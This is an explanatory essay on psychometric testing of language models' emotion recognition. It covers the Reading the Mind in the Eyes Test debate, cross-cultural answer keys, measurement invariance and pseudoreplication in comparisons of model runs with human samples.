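Song, Leng and colleagues built a test with Chinese actors and judges (*Development and Validation of a Multimodal Emotion Recognition Ability Test*, 2026). They argue that Chinese people who do badly on tests with Western faces may be unfamiliar with the expressions rather than poor at recognising emotions.

Six acting students performed short scenarios for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, each at five levels of intensity. The ideas for the scenarios came from interviews with actors, earlier research and ChatGPT-4. The students sometimes spoke meaningless numbers and sometimes performed silently. Filming them from three angles produced 2,160 videos.

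Three of the actors who hadn't filmed with the performer judged each video, and the answer key used the emotion that at least two of them chose. That emotion matched the script for 95 percent of the videos. Ordinary Chinese viewers chose the scripted emotion 75 percent of the time on average, but their success rate on individual videos ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Unlike the Eyes Test, this test also has an answer key for intensity, which is the average of the three actors' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A test-taker gets 2 points for a rating within 0.5 of that average, 1 point for a rating within 1.5, and 0 points otherwise.

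Culture could make a big difference to the intensity score. Song and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asians express emotions with more restraint than Westerners. Suppose the actors rate a restrained display of anger as 4. A viewer used to stronger displays might recognise the anger but rate it 2, and so get full marks for the emotion and none for the intensity. A model trained mostly on Western pictures might do the same, and a test that scored only the emotion would not reveal the error.

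The test's six emotions come from Western basic emotion theory, so it is less local than it looks. The judges were young actors with similar training, which Song and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answer key.

The final version has 61 videos and an overall reliability of 0.86. Most of that reliability probably comes from the intensity questions. In the earlier 90-video version, reliability was 0.91 for intensity but only 0.61 for naming the emotion, which is below the usual minimum. Scores on the two parts were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08), so a single total may combine two different skills.

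Song and colleagues tested only Chinese people and no models, so nobody knows how much the local answer key changes anyone's score. Researchers could find out fairly easily using the same videos. American actors could judge the performances to produce a second key. Researchers could then score Chinese viewers, American viewers and a model against both keys.

### When the judges come from several cultures

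No published study appears to have scored a model's reading of faces against separate answer keys from several cultures. The closest recent work, *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses paintings and other art. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic separately judged each of its 6,792 artworks, choosing from nine options such as awe, sadness and "other". The correct answer for each language group is the emotion that most of its viewers said the artwork evoked in them.

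All three groups gave the same majority answer for only 14 percent of the artworks, and all three gave different answers for 20 percent. In one example, a solitary figure looking at the moon makes Chinese viewers sad, while English and Arabic speakers feel contentment.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each group had only about 4.5 judges per artwork. Suppose that, for every picture, half the people in one culture feel awe, a quarter feel fear and a quarter feel sadness. If three panels of three people from that culture judged the pictures, and you kept only those on which every panel reached a majority, all three panels would agree on about 25 percent of them. Chen and colleagues don't report how often two panels from the same culture agree, which would show how much of the difference is cultural.

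They tested 16 models, telling each one which culture's reaction to predict. Every model did best on English. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 39% | 38% |

Qwen3.6-27B could evidently learn to predict Chinese viewers' answers but hadn't done so in its original training, so the gap isn't simply due to those answers being harder to predict. After extra training on other artworks from the benchmark, the model reached 77 percent on Chinese, compared with 67 on English and 62 on Arabic. Chinese viewers also agreed with each other slightly more than the other groups did.

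What the model learned is less clear. If Chinese viewers choose contentment for a large share of the artworks, a model could improve its score substantially just by predicting "contentment" more often. Testing the trained model without the images would show how much of its improvement came from learning which labels are common.

The results don't apply directly to faces, because feeling sad at a picture is different from seeing that someone in it is sad. But they show that a model can score well against an English-speaking group's answer key and much worse against another group's.

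A benchmark can include scenes from many cultures without testing whether results hold across them. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,095 questions about what people think and feel in scenes of rituals, clothing and social life from many cultures. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped draft the questions and answers, and people reviewed them. The best of the ten models tested got about 94 percent right.

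That score is high partly because the answers came from GPT-4.1. A model trained on similar data may well give the same answers about a wedding in another country, even if the guests would disagree. Al Nazi and colleagues also suspect that models pick the answer that sounds most positive and socially constructive. The benchmark includes pictures of different cultures but no separate answers from members of each culture.

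### The language of the question

Translating the answer options can change a test even when the photographs stay the same. A common English word may have only a rare equivalent in Mandarin, and two words with clearly different meanings in one language may have translations that mean almost the same thing in another. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, all the German participants chose among German words and all the Chinese participants chose among Mandarin words, so the study can't separate the effects of language from those of culture.

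Researchers can test the same model in any language it knows. A study of written questions found that models matched Mexican views better in English than in Spanish, the opposite of what one might expect. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer as European Americans or Latin Americans and rate how strongly they would express 12 emotions in everyday situations. They compared the ratings with those of 598 people from the two groups.

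Among human participants, Latin Americans more strongly expressed emotions that connect them to others, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans more strongly expressed emotions that set them apart, such as pride and anger. All six models gave the connecting emotions higher ratings for both groups, which was wrong for European Americans. That group is well represented in the models' training data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the error.

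Bhattacharyya and colleagues first wrote the Latin American prompts in Spanish. When they switched to English, all six models matched the human findings better overall. Each model gained a point for every human pattern it reproduced and lost one for every pattern it reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 2 to 6, while Mistral's rose only from 1 to 2.

One possible reason is that the models learned about Latin American culture mostly from English texts. If so, a model asked in English might describe the culture more accurately, but from an outsider's perspective. The study used no pictures, so it is unclear whether language would have a similar effect on how models read faces.

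Researchers could test this by asking GPT-4o about the Eyes Test photographs in English and in Mandarin, and scoring both sets of answers against a British key and a Chinese one. The most informative items would be those on which the two keys differ. If GPT-4o chose the British answer on those items in both languages, it would be applying a British reading to everyone. If it switched to the Chinese answer in Mandarin, its reading of the same eyes would depend on the language of the question.

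## Do these tests measure mind-reading even in people?

GPT-4o's lead on the Eyes Test reflects better mind-reading only if the test measures mind-reading in people, and psychologists disagree about whether it does. The US National Institute of Mental Health endorses the test as a "current best option" for assessing how people understand mental states, while researchers led by Wendy Higgins want everyone to stop using it.

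According to *Validity* (2024), a textbook chapter, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, not just of the test. So Eyes Test scores could be good evidence of how well someone recognises expressions but poor evidence of their theory of mind.

### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence that a test measures a construct such as theory of mind is always indirect. Higgins and three colleagues looked for six kinds of it in a 2024 review:

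- Internal consistency means that people who do well on some items tend to do well on the others.
- Stability over time means that people get similar scores when they retake the test weeks or months later.
- Factor structure is the pattern of correlations between items, which should fit the number of abilities the test is supposed to measure.
- Convergence means that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability.
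- Divergence means that scores correlate much less with tests of other abilities, such as vocabulary.
- Known-group evidence comes from groups that researchers already believe to differ in the ability, and that should therefore get different average scores.

The first three show only that a test measures something consistently, not what it measures.

### The case against the Eyes Test

The review covers 1,461 studies that used the Eyes Test. The critics report in The Transmitter that 63 percent of the studies gave none of the six kinds of evidence, and that the evidence in the rest was often poor. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, which uses the test despite its problems, cites the review's finding that values of Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, with 58 percent below the usual minimum of 0.70.

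Only 13 of the 1,461 studies examined factor structure. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 13 found a poor fit, left out information readers need to judge the result, or both.

Factor analysis checks whether a few underlying abilities, called factors, could produce the correlations between items. Each item has a *loading* on a factor, which works like a correlation between them. If a single ability explains all the correlations, two items with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. A good factor model approximately predicts the correlations for nearly all of the test's 630 pairs of items.

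In their 2022 study of American adults, Higgins and colleagues found no model that fitted adequately. One statistical rule suggested 12 factors, but seven of those consisted of a single item. A three-factor model made more sense, because its factors resembled thoughtfulness, negative emotion and flirtation. But nine items belonged to none of the three, and the items for "upset" and "worried" didn't load on the negative emotion factor. In the same sample, eight items failed the test's own inclusion rules.

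Even items with the same target word were only weakly correlated. The two items with the answer "cautious" correlated at only 0.10, so someone who recognised one was hardly more likely than anyone else to recognise the other.

The 2025 paper repeated the analysis on nine datasets. A standard index of fit, which should exceed 0.95, ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 for a model that assumes the items measure a single ability. Two other indices looked acceptable in seven of the datasets, but they are worse at detecting a wrong model when the items correlate weakly, as these do. Dividing the items into positive, negative and neutral groups improved the fit only slightly, and the factors for negative and neutral items were almost identical.

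These results don't suggest that the test measures several distinct abilities. In eight of the nine datasets, a plot used to choose the number of factors was consistent with just one. But this factor is weak. In the largest dataset, the average loading was 0.34, so the factor explains about 12 percent (0.34 squared) of the differences between people on a typical item.

A test like this can still have a respectable alpha, because alpha rises with the number of items. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them, then

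alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises with the number of items, even when the items are only weakly correlated. If right-or-wrong answers have an average correlation of 0.07, a 36-item test has an alpha of 0.73, while a 10-item test has an alpha of 0.43. An alpha above 0.70 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the items measure the same thing.

Some versions of the test do better. *The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, which includes a validation study of 200 Italian students, supports a one-factor model. Lee and colleagues found that a three-factor model, with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral items, fitted the Korean version well. However, these results support different models, and 200 people is a small sample for testing either.

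*Confirmatory factor analysis of the Brief Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2022) reports strong evidence from three large samples that a 10-item short form of the test measures a single attribute. The full test's more complex structure may therefore come partly from its weaker items, which researchers could drop.

Stability over time is a strength of the test. In the Italian study, the two sets of scores agreed at 0.83 (where 1 is perfect agreement), even though alpha was only 0.61. In *Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test*, Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues (2013) gave a Spanish version to 358 undergraduates twice, a year apart. Higgins and colleagues (2022) count this among the studies with acceptable results. Something about people's performance seems to last, though some of the agreement may come from people remembering their earlier answers.

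### The defence

In *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, Murphy and Hall (2024) call the 2024 review "otherwise impressive" but reject its conclusion that researchers should abandon the test.

They argue, first, that the review confuses poor reporting with poor validity. Most researchers who use the Eyes Test are studying something else, such as schizophrenia or ageing, and many don't re-examine the test. That is bad practice, but it is no more evidence against the test than a doctor's failure to publish a thermometer's calibration is evidence that the thermometer is wrong. The 63 percent figure therefore reflects researchers' reporting habits, and only the results in the other 37 percent bear on the test's validity.

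Murphy and Hall also argue that the review gave too much weight to factor analysis and internal consistency, and too little to how scores relate to other measures. This is a serious objection, because a test can be useful even if its items correlate only weakly. People who know the capital of Peru aren't much more likely than others to know who wrote *Middlemarch*, but the total score on a long general-knowledge quiz is still a fair measure of how much someone knows. Similarly, recognising flirtation and recognising suspicion may depend on partly different experience, but a total score across many expressions could still measure someone's general ability to recognise them.

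There is a good deal of evidence from other measures. *Sty in the Mind’s Eye*, a meta-analysis by Kittel and colleagues, combines 61 studies with 8,611 people and reports these average correlations with the Eyes Test:

| Other measure | Correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Other tests of theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.32 |
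| Cognitive empathy (understanding others' feelings) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The last column gives estimates of what the correlations would be if the tests had no random error. The usual method is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.65 and correlate at 0.33, the corrected correlation is 0.33 / √(0.73 × 0.65), or 0.48.

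The scores clearly contain some information about people, because random error alone can't produce correlations that recur across dozens of studies. The correlations are also highest with emotion perception, as the tests' defenders would want.

The low correlations with empathy are weak evidence against the tests, because researchers usually measure empathy with questionnaires, and people's ratings of themselves often match their test performance poorly. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 24,897 people in which scores on memory tests correlated at 0.15 with people's ratings of their own memory. In their own data, both Eyes Tests correlated at 0.12 to 0.14 with a questionnaire about communication skills, which is about as high as one could expect.

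Kim and colleagues also provide evidence that both Eyes Tests measure something other than processing speed. Scores on the tests were only weakly related to how many symbols people could match to numbers in 90 seconds. Scores on the two tests also agree closely, so whatever the original measures doesn't depend on its particular photographs. It could still depend on the format and vocabulary, which the two tests share.

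### The reply and newer evidence

The critics answered in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (published online in December 2024 and in the journal's February 2025 issue). They say their case rests not only on missing reports and factor analysis but also on external evidence, such as correlations with other tests, and "substantive" evidence about whether the items suit the ability they are meant to measure. On this basis, they go beyond calling the scores unsubstantiated and now argue that the scores are unlikely to be valid measurements of social cognitive ability. They stand by their advice to stop using the scores as such measurements.

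The two sides are partly arguing about different interpretations of the scores. According to the reply, Murphy and Hall maintain that the scores are generally valid for assessing *emotion recognition*, which is a narrower claim than the one the test became famous for. A real disagreement remains, because recognising emotions is part of social cognition, but a reader could accept all of Murphy and Hall's conclusions and still doubt that the test measures theory of mind.

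An example in The Transmitter shows why the critics worry about the test items. The options for one photograph are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", all negative. People in a 2011 study who rated the photograph without seeing the words found the expression positive on average. Many people taking the test still choose the target answer, "distrustful", perhaps because the other three options fit even worse.

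In *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem across the whole test. They asked 640 students at three American universities to take the test and rate how well each of the four words described each picture. In a quarter of the items, the students rated a distractor about as highly as the target, so a test-taker can lose a point for choosing a word that people think fits about equally well.

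The rest of Hafner and colleagues' evidence is mixed. Internal consistency was acceptable, and scores had a small positive correlation with one of two empathy questionnaires. They recommend new pictures and a better structure, which is milder than the critics' advice to give up on the test.

### Autism and the problem of circular evidence

The original evidence that the Eyes Test measures theory of mind came largely from comparing groups expected to differ in that ability. Autistic adults scored lower than other adults, and according to Baron-Cohen's theory, autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind.

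The critics point out in The Transmitter that this reasoning is circular. Researchers cite autistic people's low scores as evidence both that autistic people have trouble with theory of mind and that the test measures it. To avoid this, they would need independent evidence for one claim or the other.

Low scores can also have other causes. Some autistic people find it uncomfortable to look at eyes. Higgins and colleagues (2022) found that people in general scored slightly higher if they felt more comfortable with the pictures (a correlation of 0.19). People with schizophrenia, anorexia, bipolar disorder or a brain injury also tend to score lower, and these conditions can affect much more than theory of mind.

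Oakley and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Higgins and colleagues, proposed a more specific explanation. Many autistic people also have alexithymia (difficulty labelling emotions). Oakley and colleagues found that alexithymia predicted Eyes Test scores better than an autism diagnosis or autistic traits did. They concluded that autistic people's low scores reflect the trouble recognising emotions that comes with alexithymia, not a deficit in theory of mind.

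Higgins and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. In their general-population sample, Eyes Test scores correlated significantly with all three parts of an alexithymia questionnaire, but not with total scores on an autism questionnaire. Results for the individual parts of the autism questionnaire were more confusing. People who reported more difficulty with imagination scored lower on the Eyes Test, but people who reported more difficulty with social skills scored higher, which neither interpretation of the test would predict.

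### Emotions, words or general ability?

The meta-analysis by Kittel and colleagues also concludes that the Eyes Test works more like a test of emotion perception than a test of theory of mind. But the difference is small, with average correlations of 0.33 for emotion perception tests and 0.29 for theory-of-mind tests. This could be because emotion tests resemble the Eyes Test in format, or because theory-of-mind tests correlate weakly with one another. Individual theory-of-mind tests can also correlate more strongly with the Eyes Test than the average. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 between the Eyes Test and the Short Story Task, which it uses as another measure of theory of mind.

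Correlations with emotional intelligence complicate the view that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition. In *The 'Reading the mind in the Eyes' test and emotional intelligence*, Megías-Robles, Gutiérrez-Cobo and colleagues (2020) gave 874 people in Spain the Eyes Test and a 141-item emotional intelligence test with right and wrong answers. The emotional intelligence test has four parts, which cover perceiving emotions, using them in thinking, understanding them and managing them. Total scores on the two tests correlated at 0.29.

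Eyes Test scores correlated at 0.32 with the part on understanding emotions, but at only 0.16 with the part on perceiving them. If the Eyes Test mainly measured emotion recognition, the perceiving part should have been the best predictor. Unreliable measurement doesn't explain the gap, because the understanding part was the less reliable of the two. Correcting for unreliability widens the gap, with correlations of about 0.50 for understanding and 0.21 for perceiving. On the harder half of the Eyes Test, understanding was the only part that still helped to predict scores.

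Megías-Robles and colleagues, who include Baron-Cohen, take this as a sign that the Eyes Test involves more than recognising emotions and can serve as a test of theory of mind. But as they acknowledge, understanding emotions includes knowing emotion words, so the result also fits the idea that the Eyes Test is partly a vocabulary test. There is also some doubt about the part on perceiving emotions, which seems to work differently from other tests of emotion perception. Together, the parts explained only 12 percent of the variation in Eyes Test scores.

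Vocabulary is a rival explanation for scores on a test with answers like "despondent" and "aghast". The correlation of 0.25 in the meta-analysis supports it, and Hafner and colleagues found that students who knew the words better scored higher. A person may read the eyes correctly and still choose the wrong answer because they don't know what "despondent" means. Test-takers can usually consult a glossary, but a definition doesn't fully convey how people use a word.

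Kim and colleagues' evidence that the tests measure something other than vocabulary is weaker than it seems, because their vocabulary test had only five items and a reliability of 0.36. Even if it had measured the same attribute as half of the Eyes Test (reliability 0.45), the expected correlation would have been only about √(0.36 × 0.45), or 0.40. The observed correlations were lower, but five items are too few to estimate precisely how much the tests overlap.

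Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation either. The Eyes Test shares about 10 percent of its variation with vocabulary, 15 percent with other theory-of-mind tests and 23 percent with emotion perception (the squares of the corrected correlations in the table). These shares overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, but a good part of the share with emotion perception would remain after allowing for vocabulary.

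General mental ability may also contribute to Eyes Test scores. Higgins and colleagues had people read a story of about 200 words and answer true-or-false questions without looking back. Eight questions were about what the characters thought, and eight tested memory for plain facts. The Eyes Test correlated with both sets. A pure test of theory of mind should correlate only weakly with memory for facts, so concentration or general ability may help people on both tests. The weak link with processing speed is evidence against a large role for general ability, though speed is only one component of it.

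The score therefore seems to reflect both expression recognition and vocabulary, and probably some general ability. It may also reflect theory of mind, but the correlations don't separate that from the rest.

### How precise is one person's score?

Even a test that measures the right ability can measure it imprecisely. Psychologists calculate the *standard error of measurement* from the standard deviation of the scores and the test's reliability:

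standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The Eyes Test has a standard deviation of about 5 items, and Kim and colleagues report a reliability of 0.74, so the standard error of measurement is 5 × √(1 − 0.74), or about 2.5 items. A 95 percent margin is roughly twice that, or 5 items either way. Someone who scores 26 might therefore average anywhere from 21 to 31 over many equivalent tests.

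The margin is larger when comparing two people, because both scores contain error. It grows by a factor of √2, to about 7 items, so someone who gets 30 right isn't reliably better than someone who gets 24. Chance also affects cut-offs, since someone whose long-run average is 24 would score below 22 about one time in six.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. The 2001 norm sample had a standard deviation of only 3.6. If its scores had the same error of 2.5 items, about half of the variance between people was error, which gives a reliability of about 0.5.

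Group averages are much more precise than individual scores because random errors tend to cancel out. For 100 people with a standard deviation of 5, the average has a margin of error of about 1 item either way. The test can therefore be useful for comparing groups even if it is too imprecise to assess one person, and this kind of error has little effect on the human averages that models are compared with. But larger samples don't remove the influence of vocabulary, so a group that knows the words better will still have an advantage.

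### The film test and posed faces

The MASC, the film about a dinner party, is more reliable than the Eyes Test. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 tests of theory of mind. About half of them, including the Eyes Test, had unsatisfactory internal consistency among people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Only the MASC and a test of recognising social blunders were satisfactory across populations.

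The evidence for the MASC comes from only four studies, compared with 41 for the Eyes Test. Two of the four found an alpha of 0.85 in samples that mixed autistic and non-autistic people. Mixed samples usually contain a wider range of ability, which raises alpha, so it may be lower in groups such as university students.

Tsui and colleagues also use two criteria for whether a test requires theory of mind. The test-taker must need to infer a mental state, rather than rely on something simpler such as a learned association, and must need to distinguish that state from their own. A person could pass many Eyes Test items by associating a certain look with a certain word. It is harder to see how someone could use an association to work out why Sandra asks Michael about Sweden, so the MASC is more likely to measure theory of mind, although memory and language surely help there too.

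Sets of posed faces such as NimStim are harder to judge because reliability depends on the test each researcher builds from them. Kim and colleagues note that tests of ordinary expressions have long had ceiling effects, where most people score close to the maximum. If nearly everyone recognises all ten smiles in a test, those items barely help distinguish people who are better at reading faces. The Eyes Test largely avoids this problem, but partly by using harder words, which is one reason vocabulary affects scores.

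## Does a score mean the same for a model as for a person?

Even if the Eyes Test did measure mind-reading in people, GPT-4o's score of 32 out of 36 could mean something else. Evidence that a test works in one population supports an interpretation of its scores only for that population. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, whose reading is stable only because it has reached the top of its scale.

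### What goes with a high score?

A person's Eyes Test score helps a psychologist predict other things about them. People who score low also tend to do worse on other emotion tests and are more likely to have certain diagnoses. Children's scores on theory-of-mind tests correlate with milestones in their social development. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) points out that no comparable milestones exist for language models.

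A model's scores can be compared with its behavior outside the test, though not with a diagnosis or school friendships, as a person's can. If scores meant roughly what they mean in people, the highest-scoring models should also be the best at tasks such as noticing that a customer on a video call is getting upset. No published study appears to have checked this for the Eyes Test, the Multiracial Eyes Test or the MASC.

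Studies of other human tests suggest that a score may not mean the same for a model as for a person. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with what the models did in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, found a similar mismatch for personality. The model Mixtral-8x7b scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire, but its open-ended answers to short scenarios scored 5.

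A questionnaire relies on the model's description of itself, which can be wrong. The Eyes Test doesn't, which removes one way the score could fail to match the model's behaviour. This makes a link between score and behaviour more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

Lin also cites a stricter requirement from validity theory, that the attribute must exist in the test-taker and differences in it must cause differences in the score. Xing and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used emotion vectors to change an open model's answers about faces. There is no similar evidence for GPT-4o.

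### An item that is easier for one group

Suppose two people are equally good at reading faces, but one grew up speaking English and the other learned it at school. On an item with the target word "aghast", the first has an 80 percent chance of being right and the second 60 percent, because the native speaker is more likely to know the word. On a test with many such items, native speakers will score higher on average even if both groups read faces equally well.

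Such a test lacks measurement invariance, which comparisons between countries also require. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the standard formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, g for the group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answers.

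Models probably have an advantage over people in vocabulary, because words like "despondent" appear many times in their training data. Suppose the average person misses two items on the Eyes Test because of unfamiliar words, and a model misses none for that reason. A model that was exactly as good as the average person at reading eyes would score 28, compared with the person's 26.

Vocabulary probably doesn't explain much of GPT-4o's lead over people, though. If it did, the lead should be smaller on the Multiracial Eyes Test, which uses simpler words. Instead, it is 19 percentage points without examples, compared with 18 on the original test. Other differences could matter more, such as whether the model has seen the photographs before.

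To look for such items, psychologists often use a simple model of each one:

score on item = α + λ × ability + random error

The intercept α reflects how easy the item is, and the loading λ reflects how much a person's chances of answering correctly improve with ability. For "aghast", α differs between the groups. Comparing two groups' averages requires α and λ to be the same in both groups, a condition called *scalar invariance*. Items scored right or wrong need to meet a close equivalent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a difference between people's and models' averages as a difference in the attribute until they have shown scalar invariance.

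This strict requirement applies only to some claims. GPT-4o matches the answer key more often than most people whether or not the test is invariant, but this shows that it is better than most people at recognising emotions only if the test is invariant.

The studies that gave these tests to models couldn't have checked for invariance, because each tested only a few models. Estimating λ requires test-takers who differ in ability, since λ is the covariance of the item score with ability, divided by the variance of ability. If GPT-4o is the only model tested, its ability doesn't vary between runs, so the covariance and the variance are both zero and λ is undefined.

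### How invariance fails on personality tests

Invariance can fail badly on personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard personality inventory tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits that the inventory measures in people. Even so, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a test's internal consistency, sometimes looked acceptable.

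Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this with 56 models and 20,993 people. Their method uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who likes to agree will agree with both. Across test-takers, the covariance between average answers to the two kinds of statement is therefore:

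covariance = variance in the tendency to agree − variance in the trait

A negative correlation means that test-takers differ mainly in the trait, while a positive one means that they differ mainly in how much they agree with everything. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Across the five traits, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, but 9 to 16 percent between people. This bias was weaker but still present in the proprietary models, which were the most capable ones tested.

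The same bias can't explain high scores on the Eyes Test, because the test has no statements to agree with and a model that always picked the first word would score close to chance. Li and colleagues also found that models answered more consistently on theory-of-mind and emotional intelligence tasks than on questions about preferences. The warning about alpha still applies, since a test can look reliable in models while measuring something different from what it measures in people.

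### A hundred runs, one test-taker

Luck can account for all the variation between GPT-4o's runs, but not for all the variation between people. If everyone had the same 71 percent chance of getting any item right, luck alone would give Eyes Test scores a standard deviation of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 36), or 7.6 percentage points. The standard deviation in the large online sample is 14 points. Luck therefore leaves about 70 percent of the variance unexplained, which fits the test's reliability of 0.74.

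If GPT-4o had a 90 percent chance of getting each item right, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. The actual figure is 3, so there is no sign that some runs are better at the test than others. The spread is smaller because GPT-4o gets most items right nearly every time and a few wrong nearly every time.

Akben and colleagues' statistical model treats each run of GPT-4o as another respondent, as if runs differed from each other in the way people do. They argue that the model allows for the difference in sample size between 100 runs and 17,680 people, but that doesn't solve this problem, and neither would more runs.

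This kind of mistake, called *pseudoreplication*, can decide whether a result counts as statistically significant. In the study of the MASC, Refoua and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro significantly outperformed the students, with Z = 2.24 and p = 0.025. (Z is the difference divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large by luck.) Gemini averaged 38.5 over six runs, 5.31 points more than the students' 33.19, and the students' standard deviation was 5.79. The result depends on how many test-takers Gemini counts as:

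| Gemini's runs treated as | Calculation | Z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different people | 5.31 / (5.79 / √6) | 2.25 | 0.025 |
| One test-taker | 5.31 / 5.79 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Sixty different people, if there had been 60 runs with the same average | 5.31 / (5.79 / √60) | 7.1 | Below 0.001 |

The first row reproduces the published result, apart from rounding. Treated as one test-taker, Gemini scores 0.92 standard deviations above the student mean, near the 82nd percentile, so its score is not unusual. The published method can't be right, because anyone could make the result as significant as they liked by running the model more times, as the last row shows.

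The six runs can still be used to estimate Gemini's average score if it took this same test many more times. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.64, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. This version of Gemini therefore almost certainly scores above the average student on these 45 questions.

Two results on gestures in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* also show how much the way of counting matters. The paper reports no significant difference between the three Gemini models (p = 0.69), although their accuracy ranged over 11 points, from 60 to 71 percent. Yet it reports that Gemini Pro 2, at 71 percent, did significantly worse than people, at 77 percent (p = 0.001), a gap of only 6 points.

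This is probably because the researchers counted different things in the two tests. The test between models produced a statistic of 0.75. If they had treated every answer as independent, the statistic would have been about 20 and the difference highly significant. So they must have used something like one accuracy figure per clip or per emotion. In the comparison with people, they counted all 720 answers about the 36 clips.

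A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of repetitions per clip, and ρ is how strongly answers to the same clip resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 20 repetitions and a ρ of 0.9, the 720 answers carry about as much information as 40 independent answers. Pro 2's accuracy then has a margin of error of about 14 points, more than twice the gap between its accuracy and people's.

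### Should researchers adapt human tests or replace them?

Some researchers accept giving human tests to models if controls are added, an approach often called *machine psychology*. Li and colleagues first ask whether an attribute makes sense for a model. They reject emotional variability, because people's emotions come from biological mechanisms that models lack, but accept the ability to understand emotions. They then check whether answers stay the same when they paraphrase the questions, reorder the options or add misleading content. They also check whether similar questions get similar answers and whether raters of open-ended answers agree.

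Such controls can reveal a misleading score. Lin describes an earlier study of written tests in which GPT-4 seemed unable to recognise a faux pas when asked whether the speaker had known that a remark would hurt. It succeeded when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 had apparently worked out the answer to the first question but avoided giving a definite one. Another model, LLaMA2-70B, passed the standard test but couldn't tell the relevant cases apart.

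The weakness of Li and colleagues' approach is that all five checks concern reliability, so a model could pass them all while basing its answers on something other than the attribute being tested.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. They object to treating the scores as measurements of human traits, but not to using benchmarks to rank models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also opposes simply applying human tests to models, but it defends the attempt to measure general capabilities, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task its users will give it.

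The comparison with a pulse suits personality better than emotion recognition. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to be neurotic. But identifying the emotion in a photograph of a frightened woman is a real task for a model, and whether she was frightened doesn't depend on who is looking at her. A test built for AI would still need human faces and an answer key based on people. The best argument for new tests is therefore practical. Developers could keep the items secret, write harder ones and choose them based on how models differ.

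New tests also wouldn't settle what counts as a test-taker, which Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem. Some researchers treat a model as an individual, and others treat its answers as a population. The paper cites a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, but many of these are variants of a few originals, so it is hard to say what a representative sample would be.

Another option is to keep the human items but look at more than the total. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) takes this approach to school tests, using *item response theory*. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

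P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

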